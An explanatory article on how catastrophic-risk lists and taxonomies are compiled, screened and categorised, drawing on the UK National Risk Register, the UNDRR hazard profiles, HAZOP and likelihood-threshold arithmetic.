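# Lists and taxonomies of catastrophic risks: how they are built, used and checked for gaps

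## What a list of catastrophic risks is and what it is for

A list of catastrophic risks names events that its compilers think could do harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war, a power grid failure or a large volcanic eruption. Governments keep such lists to plan for emergencies. Researchers draw them up to work out which dangers threaten humanity as a whole, and artificial intelligence companies list the harms their own systems might cause. The lists range from a handful of entries to well over a hundred.

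Most compilers of these lists work in roughly the same order. They collect candidates, drop those below some minimum likelihood or harm, sort the rest into categories, score them, and then plan and spend money on the ones near the top. If nobody thinks of a hazard at the start, no official estimates its likelihood and no department writes a plan for it. Much of the argument about these lists concerns that weakness.

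### The basic terms

We can define the terms used here with the example of an eruption in Iceland. The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, an online entry in the UK's public risk register, describes such an eruption in some detail.

A hazard is a process, event or deliberate act that could cause harm. Here it is the eruption and its ash, which is made of fine, sharp particles of rock and glass. Winds can carry ash thousands of kilometres, and it damages engines, flight instruments and windscreens, according to the UK government's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions*. Exposure means the people, assets and systems that the hazard can reach. Here they are aircraft, their passengers and their freight. If the wind carries the ash north, away from the UK, the hazard is the same but the exposure is much smaller. Vulnerability is a feature of a society or system that makes it suffer more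 when a hazard strikes. A hospital that flies in a medicine and holds two days' stock is more vulnerable to closed airspace than one that holds a month's. A scenario is a specific description of how a hazard unfolds and what it does. In the main scenario of the Cabinet Office entry, an eruption lasts three months, severely disrupting flights for up to 15 days and moderately disrupting them on 10 more.

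*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which risk analysts still cite, defines a hazard as a source of danger and says that risk also includes the likelihood of that source causing actual harm. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. The paper expresses this loosely as risk = hazard / safeguards. It counts awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk from it. By that reasoning, a list of hazards reduces risk a little if the right people read it.

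A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human welfare on a global scale, and an Icelandic ash cloud falls far short of that. Authors set the threshold differently. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations' disaster risk office, collects several versions. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed the deaths of a quarter of the population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The threshold determines which risks are listed. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on the upper estimates, so it may meet the first threshold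 but falls short of the second by a factor of 40 or more. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the world's population at the time.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most authors treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risks. In the worst variation in the Cabinet Office entry, an eruption of magnitude 7 or more on the volcanic explosivity index (which runs from 0 to 8) spreads ash and gas across the northern hemisphere. If harvests then failed and a tenth of humanity starved, this would be a global catastrophe under the 2016 threshold, but it would be existential only if the survivors died out or never recovered. The nearest precedent is the prehistoric eruption of Toba in Indonesia. Some researchers link it to a collapse in human numbers,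 though the link is much contested and humanity recovered.

### Lists, taxonomies, rankings and registers

A plain list only names hazards, such as "volcanic eruption", "drought" and "pandemic". A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for placing each hazard in them. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) puts volcanic eruptions under "natural and environmental hazards", one of nine themes, and acknowledges that several risks would fit under more than one theme. A ranking orders hazards by some measure, so its compilers have to judge how likely each one is, how bad it would be, or both. A risk register is a list that somebody maintains, usually with a score and an owner for each risk.

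It helps to know which kind of document one is judging, because each kind leaves different questions open. A ranking of forty hazards doesn't show whether the compilers left out another hazard because they thought it too minor or because they never considered it. A register with owners and scores may lack worked-out categories, which makes it harder to see whether a whole class of hazard is missing.

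### Why identification comes first

ISO 31000, the general guideline on managing risk from the international standards body ISO (2018), sets out the usual sequence. An organisation first fixes its scope and the criteria it will use. It then carries out risk assessment, which consists of identification, analysis and evaluation, before treating the risks. For the eruption, identification produces the entry itself, that ash from Iceland closes UK airspace. In analysis, the organisation estimates how likely that is and how many days of flying the country would lose. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *3.2 ISO 31000:2018* describes evaluation as applying the criteria to determine the scale, significance and priority of the risk, so this is the stage at which the organisation ranks the eruption against floods and cyber attacks.

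Kaplan and Garrick's definition shows why the order matters. They argue that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The list supplies the scenario, sᵢ, in every triplet. The likelihood, pᵢ, and the loss, xᵢ, are estimates about that scenario, so without it there is nothing to estimate. The table shows triplets for three scenarios for the eruption, similar to those in the Cabinet Office entry. The losses and the first two likelihoods are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The third likelihood draws on an estimate by Cassidy and Mani (2022), reported by Sundaram and Mani, that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption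 could be as high as 1 in 6 this century, which works out at about 0.9% in any five years.

| Scenario | Likelihood over five years | Loss to the UK | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash mostly misses the UK; some people postpone travel | 20% | £1 billion | 26% |
| Up to 15 days of severe disruption to flights | 5% | £5 billion | 6% |
| Eruption of magnitude 7 or more | 1% | £500 billion | 1% |

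The last column adds the likelihoods from the bottom up, which works only if the scenarios do not overlap. Plotting this column against the losses gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They prefer the curve to the common formula "probability times consequence" because the formula can equate a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

Suppose the compilers never thought of the third scenario. The curve would then stop at £5 billion, and the chance of a larger loss would appear to be zero. The expected loss, which is the sum of each likelihood times its loss, would fall from £5.45 billion to £0.45 billion. The two remaining rows would look just as sound as before, and better data on them would not reveal the missing scenario.

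Kaplan (1997) later made this requirement explicit in *The Words of Risk Analysis* by adding a subscript "c", for "complete", to the set, meaning that the analyst wants all the possible scenarios or at least all the important ones. In 1981, he and Garrick had responded to an objection from critics of a US study of reactor safety. The critics argued that there are infinitely many possible scenarios while any analysis is finite, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and suggested adding an "other" category for whatever the list leaves out. But they denied that it counted against nuclear reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete.

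That reply works for someone choosing between two courses of action, if the gaps on each side are about equally serious. It helps an emergency planner less, because the planner has to decide what to prepare for. Looking back on the field, Garrick himself still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

### Where the lists come from

Scholars' lists grew out of popular science and philosophy. Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, worked down from the end of the universe to the collapse of civilisation in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), and the philosopher John Leslie surveyed threats to human survival in *The End of the World* (1996). Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" and, in a 2002 paper, grouped such risks by the kind of outcome. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave each of the main risks a probability. Early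 writers tended to start from a single event and trace its consequences, for instance from nuclear war to firestorms, soot in the upper atmosphere and famine. More recent researchers pay closer attention to how networks of systems fail together. Researchers in the field come from a narrow range of places. Sundaram and Mani counted papers using the field's two main terms and found that the US and UK accounted for 64.8% and Africa for 1.1%, so the lists may leave out hazards that matter to people in less represented regions.

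Government registers have a more practical origin. In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires emergency services, councils and other front-line bodies to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time, according to the London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register*. Roger Hargreaves, then head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, dated the national process to about 2005 in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry (Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). He recalled that officials used to meet and "empty their brains of every conceivable horrible situation", so planning depended on whatever those present happened to fear. Legislators sometimes write lists too. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes among its examples, but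 Sundaram and Mani could not establish how its drafters chose them.

### The two UK documents and the reasonable worst case

The UK government keeps two lists of risks. The National Security Risk Assessment is classified and is used within government and by local emergency planners. The National Risk Register, first published in 2008, is its public version. Until 2023 the two differed in structure and content. The 2023 register was the first to follow the classified assessment directly, leaving out only what the government thought too sensitive for security or commercial reasons. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

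Both documents assess each risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after the compilers have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The scenario is meant to be severe enough to challenge planners and credible enough to justify the cost of preparing, rather than to forecast what will probably happen.

The likelihood score for the eruption refers to the reasonable worst case, the scenario with 15 days of severe disruption. The Cabinet Office entry also describes a milder variation and the magnitude 7 eruption, but doesn't score them. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the government scores only the middle row of the table. Somebody who looked only at the scores would conclude that volcanoes threaten the UK mainly by disrupting aviation.

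The UK government does not claim that its list covers everything. It says in the 2023 edition that the classified assessment aims for a representative range of risks, so that planners can prepare for effects that many risks share. A list is complete to the degree that it covers the hazards that matter for its purpose. A planner doesn't need a separate entry for every cause of a blackout if the existing entries already cover a blackout of the right size and length. But a researcher who wants to know what could end civilisation does need every cause listed, since a missing one may also be one that nobody is trying to prevent.

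### What a list should provide

The most obvious benefit of a list is that it preserves knowledge when officials change jobs. Hargreaves had been in his post for about six weeks when he appeared before the Lords, but he could describe an assessment of around 130 risks because his predecessors had left him one. A register also helps officials use lessons from one disaster to prepare for another. The government first added severe space weather in 2012, in light of lessons from the Icelandic eruptions of 2010, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Solar Events* (2025).

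A list should also let readers compare risks on one scale. The UK once ran separate assessments for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and for accidents and natural hazards. Hargreaves told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that the government merged them because local planners must handle both kinds with the same resources, and that having two registers with different methods made the risks harder to compare. The scale is still not entirely uniform, because assessors look two years ahead for malicious risks and five years ahead for the rest.

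Each risk needs a named owner. In the UK the owner is a department or other public body, which also estimates the risk's likelihood and impact. This gives the work to people who know the subject, but it also lets a department assess a problem that it may have to pay to fix. Panels of outside experts review the assessments, which should limit any bias.

The last benefit is public accountability. The government released the 2026 register as a minister delivered the Annual Resilience Statement to Parliament (Defence Online, 2026), so members had the list when they heard what the government was doing about the risks. Publication is a limited check because spending on each risk is a political choice by ministers, which the scores inform but do not determine. Still, outside scrutiny can change the method. At the 2020 hearing, the astronomer Lord Rees asked why the assessment looked only two years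 ahead, when protective clothing keeps for ten or twenty years and a pandemic might come once in twenty years. Hargreaves defended the two-year horizon as the best focus for planning. The government then reviewed its method, drawing partly on the Lords inquiry, and by the 2023 edition it had extended the horizon to five years for all non-malicious risks.

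## Collecting candidate hazards and screening them

British emergency planners once relied on whatever the people in a room happened to fear. Compilers can now draw on historical records, the registers that departments keep for their own work, surveys of experts, horizon scans (organised searches for problems that are only starting to appear) and existing inventories. Each source favours some hazards over others, so a compiler who uses only one will get a lopsided list.

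### Records, departments and experts

History is the most persuasive source, because nobody can deny that a flood which has already happened is possible. Its weakness is the length of the record. If a hazard has an annual probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n years of records is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A hazard with an annual probability of 1 in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing in a century of records and a 95% chance of appearing in three centuries. If the annual probability is 1 in 100,000, the chance of it appearing in three centuries of records is only 0.3%, and reaching 95% would take about 300,000 years of records. Geologists have evidence that old for eruptions and asteroid impacts, but records of wars and epidemics are far shorter, and newly invented technologies have none.

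The UK government relies mainly on its departments to identify risks. Hargreaves (2023), in *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Cabinet Office starts each assessment by commissioning departments to identify risks in their own policy areas. Their methods vary, but they would normally consult a wide range of experts. Two boards, one of working-level officials and one made up mostly of departmental directors, oversee the process. This should produce well-informed entries, because transport officials, for example, know more about ports than a central team does. It probably works less well for hazards that fall between two departments. A department that identifies a risk is also likely to be made responsible for it, which gives its officials a reason not to report awkward ones.

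Researchers have more freedom to look outside any department's remit. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, part of an online literature review on societal collapse, describes several of their searches. Tähtinen and colleagues (2024) went through 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts and identified 153 possible crises, from hyperinflation to the militarisation of space. Sepasspour (2023) read 31 books and 7 reports to find which global catastrophic risks their authors mentioned most often, and arrived at eight: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Counting mentions works well for finding out what a field agrees on, but it is poorly suited to finding new risks because authors in a small field read one another and repeat the same examples.

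Horizon scanning is meant to correct for that. Dal Prá and colleagues (2024) asked 32 scientists to submit global issues that they thought others were overlooking. The group then cut the 96 submissions to the 15 that a majority considered most important. These include the loss of a few key trade hubs, collisions between satellites that set off a cascade of debris, and the sudden warming that would follow if people started cooling the planet artificially and then had to stop. The cut is the weak point, because a horizon scan should catch issues that only one specialist understands, and such issues are unlikely to win a majority among scientists from other fields. Anyone compiling a list from this scan would do well to ask for the 81 rejected issues too.

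### The United Nations inventory

A compiler can start with the Hazard Information Profiles, a standard list of hazards with a short description of each. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a membership body for scientific organisations, publish the list. Governments use it to agree on names for hazards and to report disaster losses in comparable terms.

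The two bodies set up a working group in May 2019 to establish which hazards the list should cover. The UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) explains how the group went about it. Its members took their candidates from existing glossaries and kept a hazard only if it met all of these criteria:

- it could affect a community
- its extent in space and time was measurable
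- measures were available both to prepare for it and to respond to it.

They also left out chains and combinations of hazards, complex human activities that they could not reduce to one hazard or a few, and underlying drivers of disaster such as climate change. They published the remaining 302 hazards in July 2020. More than 200 authors then wrote the profiles, which came out in 2021.

The criterion that measures be available makes sense for a disaster manager, who needs entries that someone can act on. It is a bad filter for a researcher who studies human extinction, because a hazard with no known defence may be the one most in need of research. The requirement for measurable extent suits a storm or a chemical spill much better than a slow loss of trust in government.

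The working group had recommended regular reviews, and the first began in 2023. Eight technical teams, one for each type of hazard, revised the profiles, and a group of users reported entries they thought were missing or redundant. The old edition had 302 entries. A draft of May 2025 gave the new total as 282, but the final figure is 281, according to the UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025). The organisers launched the new edition online on 18 August 2025 (IRDR, *UNDRR and ISC Launch Updated Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)*, 2025).

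The total fell by 21, but the list didn't become narrower. The first edition listed tsunamis separately by cause. The reviewers merged these entries because a tsunami does the same damage whether an earthquake or a landslide caused it. They merged entries for earthquakes and for several kinds of ground movement in the same way. They also added space debris and tunnel failure, rearranged the cyber hazards and wrote "chapeau" profiles, which are general entries for a whole family of hazards. The chapeau profile for toxic gases, for example, also covers gases that have no profile of their own. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how complete a list is, because it can change greatly when compilers split or merge entries.

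The spread of entries across types is more informative. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) has 83 biological hazards, including snakebite, oyster disease and rinderpest, a cattle plague that vets eradicated years ago. It has 9 societal hazards, and "financial shock" is the only economic one. Tähtinen and colleagues, who drew on different documents and experts, classed 65 of their 153 crises as political, economic or legal. A government that started from this United Nations inventory alone would have a detailed list of diseases but hardly anything on the failure of its own institutions.

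### Filtering the inventory for global catastrophe

Most of the hazards in the inventory could never threaten the whole world. In the UNDRR briefing note *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) tried to identify those that could. They surveyed specialists in expert groups linked to UNDRR, asking which of the original 302 hazards might escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 of the responses. They also reviewed the literature and consulted experts twice, before and after the survey.

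For each hazard they worked out a level of agreement, which is the share of those answering who thought that it could escalate. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said yes, so agreement was 100%. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, which gives 49%. The researchers excluded hazards with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest agreement:

- international armed conflict
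- damage to the environment caused by conflict
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- materials that emit harmful radiation
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- gases and aerosols from volcanoes
- disruption of infrastructure
- hazards involving internet-connected devices.

This quickly cuts 302 entries to 10, and the researchers present the result as a basis for working out what such hazards have in common rather than as a complete list. But agreement doesn't measure how likely a hazard is or how bad it would be, and with few respondents it can be high by chance. Suppose experts as a whole are evenly split on a hazard and only five of them answer. All five will say yes about 3% of the time (1 in 32). If all 302 hazards were like that, about nine would reach 100% agreement by chance.

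Some of the results look strange beside Sepasspour's eight. The ten include algal blooms but not asteroids, although the original inventory had entries for near-Earth objects and meteorite impacts. Either too few people answered about those entries or too many respondents had doubts about them. Algal blooms poison seafood, kill fish and can ruin a coastal economy, but it is hard to see how they could kill a tenth of humanity, the scale of loss in Stauffer and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe.

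Respondents also said that the inventory lacked climate change and artificial intelligence, and Stauffer and colleagues suggested that the coming revision could take this into account. The 2025 edition has entries for heatwaves and sea level rise, but still has none for climate change as such or for artificial intelligence. Climate change is missing because the working group decided to exclude drivers, and the exclusion of complex human activities may explain why artificial intelligence is missing. So a hazard can stay off a list even after experts have pointed out the gap, because the entry rules exclude it. The reviewers do recommend that future revisions look harder for emerging hazards.

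### Searching one system: a city's water supply

PreventionWeb's list includes "water supply failure". A city can use that entry as a reminder to consider the subject, but its engineers still have to work out how their own supply could fail. They need a structured search, in which they examine the system piece by piece, so that they depend less on what happens to come to mind.

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed one such method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in the 1960s. A small team divides the system into sections and writes down what each section is supposed to do. For each section, the team combines quantities that matter there, such as flow or pressure, with a fixed set of guide words to list possible deviations from what the designers intended. For each deviation that makes physical sense, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences and checks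 what safeguards exist.

Suppose our city takes its water from a river. A treatment plant filters it and adds chlorine, and pumps push it through a large main to covered reservoirs and on to the pipes under the streets. The table applies the seven basic guide words to the treatment plant and the main.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Candidate hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow into the main | A power cut stops the pumps | The city runs dry once the reservoirs empty |
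| More | Too much chlorine | A faulty controller, or tampering | Poisoning across the city |
| Less | Too little chlorine | Deliveries of chlorine stop | An outbreak of waterborne disease |
| As well as | Solvent in the water | A spill upstream | Contamination that the works can't remove |
| Part of | Chlorination without proper filtration | Filters overloaded after heavy rain | An outbreak of a parasite that survives chlorine |
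| Reverse | Water flows back into the main | A burst pipe lowers the pressure | A factory's chemicals enter the supply |
| Other than | The wrong chemical in the tank | A delivery driver's mistake | Poisoning of everyone served by the works |

Some of these deviations look far-fetched but have happened. In 1988 a driver emptied 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a treatment works in Cornwall, contaminating the water supply of about 20,000 people around Camelford. In Milwaukee in 1993, poor filtration let the parasite cryptosporidium into the water, and about 400,000 people fell ill. A team in either place could have found the hazard beforehand from the guide words alone.

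With five sections, four quantities and seven guide words, the team has 140 combinations to consider. Many make no sense, but the team has to rule out each one, which makes the search more thorough than a discussion. However, the method starts from the intended design, so the team looks for departures from it and is unlikely to ask whether the design itself is good. The team also considers deviations one at a time. The study covers only what is on the engineering drawing, which leaves out events such as a strike at the water company or a neighbouring city taking more water from the river.

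Hierarchical holographic modelling, which the systems engineer Yacov Haimes introduced in 1981, deals with that last problem. Analysts build several models of the system, each from a different viewpoint, and break each one down into a hierarchy of parts. The method is called holographic because a hologram also shows an object from several angles. Haimes and colleagues later used it to identify ways somebody might attack American water supplies. For our city, it might begin like this:

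| Viewpoint | Some of its parts | A hazard it brings up |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | River, works, main, reservoirs | A landslip breaks the only main |
| Organisational | Water company, contractors, regulator | The only firm that can repair the pumps goes bankrupt |
| Time | Hours, seasons, decades | Half of the skilled operators retire within five years |
| Geographical | Upstream, city, neighbours | A city upstream takes more of the river |
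| Financial | Income, debts, suppliers | The company stops paying for chemicals |
| Legal | Licences, quality standards | A court limits what the city may take in a drought |
| Control systems | Sensors, software, networks | An attacker locks the operators out |

An engineer with a drawing of the works would find the landslip and probably the attacker. Asking about time and law reveals the retirements and the court case. Analysts can then combine parts of different viewpoints. If they put "decades" together with "software", they may see that the supplier could stop updating the control program 20 years before the pumps wear out.

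Haimes's method has no natural stopping point. Seven viewpoints with five parts each give 35 parts, and there are 525 ways to pair parts from different viewpoints. The analysts also choose the viewpoints themselves, so they cannot tell from the method whether seven are enough. HAZOP has a fixed set of guide words and a definite end, so it suits a system with known boundaries. Haimes's method is better for a whole city or an economy, where much of the danger comes from outside any engineer's drawings.

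Running both, preferably with separate teams, is worthwhile if there is time. Hazards that only one team finds add to the list, and the number that both teams find helps to estimate how many they both missed. Either way, the compilers will have far more candidates than they can assess, so they need rules for dropping some.

### The UK's entry rules

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry has released Cabinet Office guidance on the rules for entry to the National Security Risk Assessment. The guidance almost certainly belongs to the 2019 assessment, because it describes a "new" method with seven dimensions of harm and a two-year window. Hargreaves gives both as features of the 2019 edition, and the 2016 assessment had only five dimensions. The guidance calls the assessment "pragmatically selective" and describes the rules as broad criteria, so officials probably used some judgement in applying them.

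A candidate risk must first either meet the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or pose a serious threat to national security.

A candidate risk must also have a credible chance of occurring within two years. For accidents and natural hazards, this generally means evidence of an annual probability of at least 1 in 100,000. For an attack, it means credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable to it. A hazard can fail this test because the evidence puts it below 1 in 100,000 or because nobody has produced any evidence, which is most likely with new hazards.

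The officials were not entirely consistent about this threshold. In their list of reasons for leaving a risk out, they apply the 1 in 100,000 to the next one to two years instead of a single year, which could halve the annual probability a hazard needs to be included. They also write it as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, instead of 0.001%. This looks like a simple slip, but a department that took the percentage literally would include hazards a hundred times rarer than other departments would. Anyone who sets a threshold should state it once, in one form, with the period it covers.

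The rule on impact is looser. A risk must be capable of considerable harm and pose a major challenge to responders, and one that scores zero in several categories of impact is unlikely to qualify. A hazard that does great harm of only one kind, such as destroying a remote ecosystem, could therefore be excluded.

Officials also try not to include several scenarios with very similar consequences, and they ask departments for generic scenarios that can represent a type of risk. If an ash cloud and an air traffic control failure would close the same airspace for the same time, one entry may cover both. Combining scenarios this way suits response planning better than prevention, and it depends on officials judging correctly, before the event, that the effects would be the same.

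Finally, assessors must have enough evidence to assess the hazard, and its description must not be so specific that they cannot complete parts of the assessment.

A department that wants to add a risk must present a case, with references, to a cross-government steering group. The group considers whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry captures, whether it is much more likely than existing entries with similar effects, and where it would fall on the risk matrix. The officials suggest three grounds for a new entry: lessons from emergencies or exercises, new research, or a change in the country's vulnerability. Two of these are easier to show once something has gone wrong, which may be one reason registers tend to gain entries after disasters.

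Risks that fail the screening go on a list called "risks under review", for officials to look at again later. This is better than deleting them, since the next team can see that somebody once considered the hazard. Some risks are on the list because their impact is too small to challenge central government, and those can safely stay there. Others are there because nobody had the evidence to assess them, and they need research. A compiler who keeps such a list should record why each hazard is on it and what would return it to the assessment. Removing a risk can soon look like a mistake. The government took disruption to aviation out of its assessment in 2009, the year before ash from Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace.

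### Longer horizons and chronic risks

The government changed two of these rules in the assessment it finished in 2022. It lengthened the horizon for non-malicious risks to five years and removed chronic risks. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. Acute risks are those that may require an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack.

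Chronic risks had never fitted the method well. Under the 2019 guidance, the owner of a risk such as modern slavery had to describe it as an increase over a set period, so that it would resemble an event. The UK Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* justifies removing chronic risks by saying that emergency planners will find a register of discrete events more usable. The government promised a separate process for chronic risks and published a first Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. That summer, in an update to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described the main assessment as its authoritative account of the most serious acute risks.

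The division depends on the kind of response a risk needs, not on how serious it is. For example, Stauffer and colleagues' respondents thought antimicrobial resistance (the ability of microbes to survive the drugs that once killed them) could cause a global catastrophe, and the Cabinet Office estimates that it kills 7,600 people a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide. It still left the register in 2023, because it has no definite start and no emergency service responds to it. Climate change and organised crime were removed at the same time. The Cabinet Office also discusses artificial intelligence among the chronic risks, though it says the technology's implications span both acute and chronic risks.

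Chronic risks can make acute ones worse, which is a drawback of keeping them on separate lists. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that follow a virus. Anyone assessing the pandemic for one list therefore needs to know what is on the other.

### What a likelihood threshold costs

A minimum likelihood, such as 1 in 100,000 a year, screens out hazards that will almost certainly not happen, but it takes no account of how much harm they would do if they did.

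| | Annual likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 1 in 200,000 | 60 million | 300 | Dropped |
| Hazard B | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Kept |

Measured by expected deaths, hazard A is 30 times worse than hazard B, and it is the one that disappears. At its likelihood, it would need to kill only 2 million people to match hazard B. (Under the officials' other wording, which allows up to two years, hazard A would come out almost exactly on the line. So the fate of a hazard that could kill 60 million people might depend on which page a department read.)

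Dropped hazards also add up. Suppose that the compilers exclude 30 hazards, each with a likelihood of 1 in 150,000 a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens in a given year is very close to

30 × 1/150,000 = 1/5,000

The combined annual probability of the 30 excluded hazards is 20 times the threshold, and over a century it comes to about 2%. If each hazard would kill 60 million people, the expected loss is 12,000 deaths a year. Each exclusion followed the rule, but together they removed a risk that would have passed the screen as a single entry.

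The result therefore depends on how finely the compilers divide their hazards. A new pandemic pathogen with a likelihood of 1 in 50,000 a year passes easily. If specialists split this risk into five virus families and submit each at 1 in 250,000, all five fail. The UK's preference for generic scenarios partly protects against this. The choice of scenario also matters, because officials score only the reasonable worst case for each hazard. More severe scenarios are less likely, so a department that wants its risk on the list has a reason to describe a milder one. The extreme version then gets no score, as with the magnitude 7 eruption in the UK register.

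### The case for having one anyway

The strongest argument for thresholds is that attention is limited. According to the UK Cabinet Office, the 2022 assessment used 25,000 pieces of data. Even if it covered as many risks as the 2020 assessment, about 130, experts had to review nearly 200 pieces of data for each one. Reviewing a hazard with a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year leaves them less time for more likely ones, such as floods. People can also always imagine more disasters, so a list with no lower limit would keep growing until it was too long for anyone to read.

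The other argument is that the evidence on very rare hazards is thin. If something like hazard B happens once a century, its likelihood can be estimated from experience. Records are too short to show that hazard A has a likelihood of 1 in 200,000. A realistic range might run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 million, which would put its expected deaths anywhere between 30 and 3,000 a year. If compilers ranked hazards on such figures, a bold enough guess about an extreme disaster would put it at the top of the list. A government can also argue that many rare hazards would cause effects, such as blackouts and food shortages, that its plans for more common hazards already cover. This is partly right, but a plan for a three-day blackout would not be adequate for one that lasted three years.

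One compromise is to lower the likelihood threshold as the harm rises. A rule that keeps anything with at least 10 expected deaths a year would retain hazard B, and would keep a hazard that kills 60 million people down to a likelihood of 1 in 6 million. This treats deaths consistently, but it relies on likelihoods that hardly anybody can estimate. An easier option is to keep the same threshold for ordinary hazards and admit any hazard that could kill more than, say, a million people as long as it has a plausible mechanism, marking its likelihood as unknown. Few hazards will qualify this way, so the list should stay manageable. The compilers should also add up the likelihoods of the hazards they drop and report the total.

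### A list written into law

The United States has taken a different approach to the largest risks by naming them in a statute. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The Act named six dangers: nuclear war, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, is the resulting assessment. It covers all six, with artificial intelligence representing emerging technologies.

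None of the six had to pass a test of likelihood. The UK rule would exclude large asteroids, because astronomers usually estimate that one a kilometre or more across, big enough to do damage worldwide, hits the Earth about once in half a million years. Existential Crunch reports that near-Earth objects were the main global catastrophe missing from the UK's assessment, while Switzerland included them. Supervolcanoes would probably pass the UK rule, since Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the largest eruptions come about 17,000 years apart on average, though with a wide margin of error.

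A short fixed list also leaves time to study each hazard in depth. RAND's researchers could compare the quality of the evidence and consider whether each risk was rising or falling. They judged that human activity was increasing the risks from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, but did not affect how often supervolcanoes erupt. Officials who think asteroids are not worth assessing also cannot leave them for later review, because the law requires the assessment.

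The drawback of naming hazards in the Act is that the list reflects what legislators had heard of in 2022. Adding one takes another vote in Congress, whereas UK officials can propose a new risk at each assessment. The phrase "emerging technologies" left some room for interpretation, but RAND settled on artificial intelligence and gave no other new technology its own chapter.

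## Dividing the hazards into categories

Even after screening, compilers may have a hundred or more hazards, too many to compare at once. Morgan, Florig and colleagues point out in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000) that any practical ranking has to group them into a manageable number of categories. The choice of categories affects which hazards people compare, which department takes charge of each one and how easy it is to notice a gap.

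### Tests of a good classification

Lundberg and Willis (2015), in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, compared ten hazards that concern the US Department of Homeland Security, including tornadoes and oil spills. They chose the hazards using four tests from Morgan and colleagues: a set of risks should be logically consistent, workable for the organisation that has to manage it, fair, and suited to the limits and biases of human judgement.

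Logical consistency means that the categories should not overlap and that together they should cover every hazard. If a register has one category for floods and another for infrastructure failures, a burst dam belongs in both, and anyone who adds up the totals counts it twice. If the only categories are natural disasters and terrorist attacks, an accidental explosion at a chemical plant fits in neither. Mathematicians call a division that puts every hazard in exactly one category a partition.

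A classification is workable if each category has somebody who can act on it. "Events that would kill more than 1,000 people" is a clear category, but no department deals with all such events. "Animal diseases" is a better category because governments employ vets who can deal with them.

Fairness is harder to check. Suppose a factory town has bad air, contaminated water and lead pipes. Under national headings for air, water and housing, each problem may look minor. A heading for harm to people in industrial towns would group these problems together, and their combined harm might be alarming.

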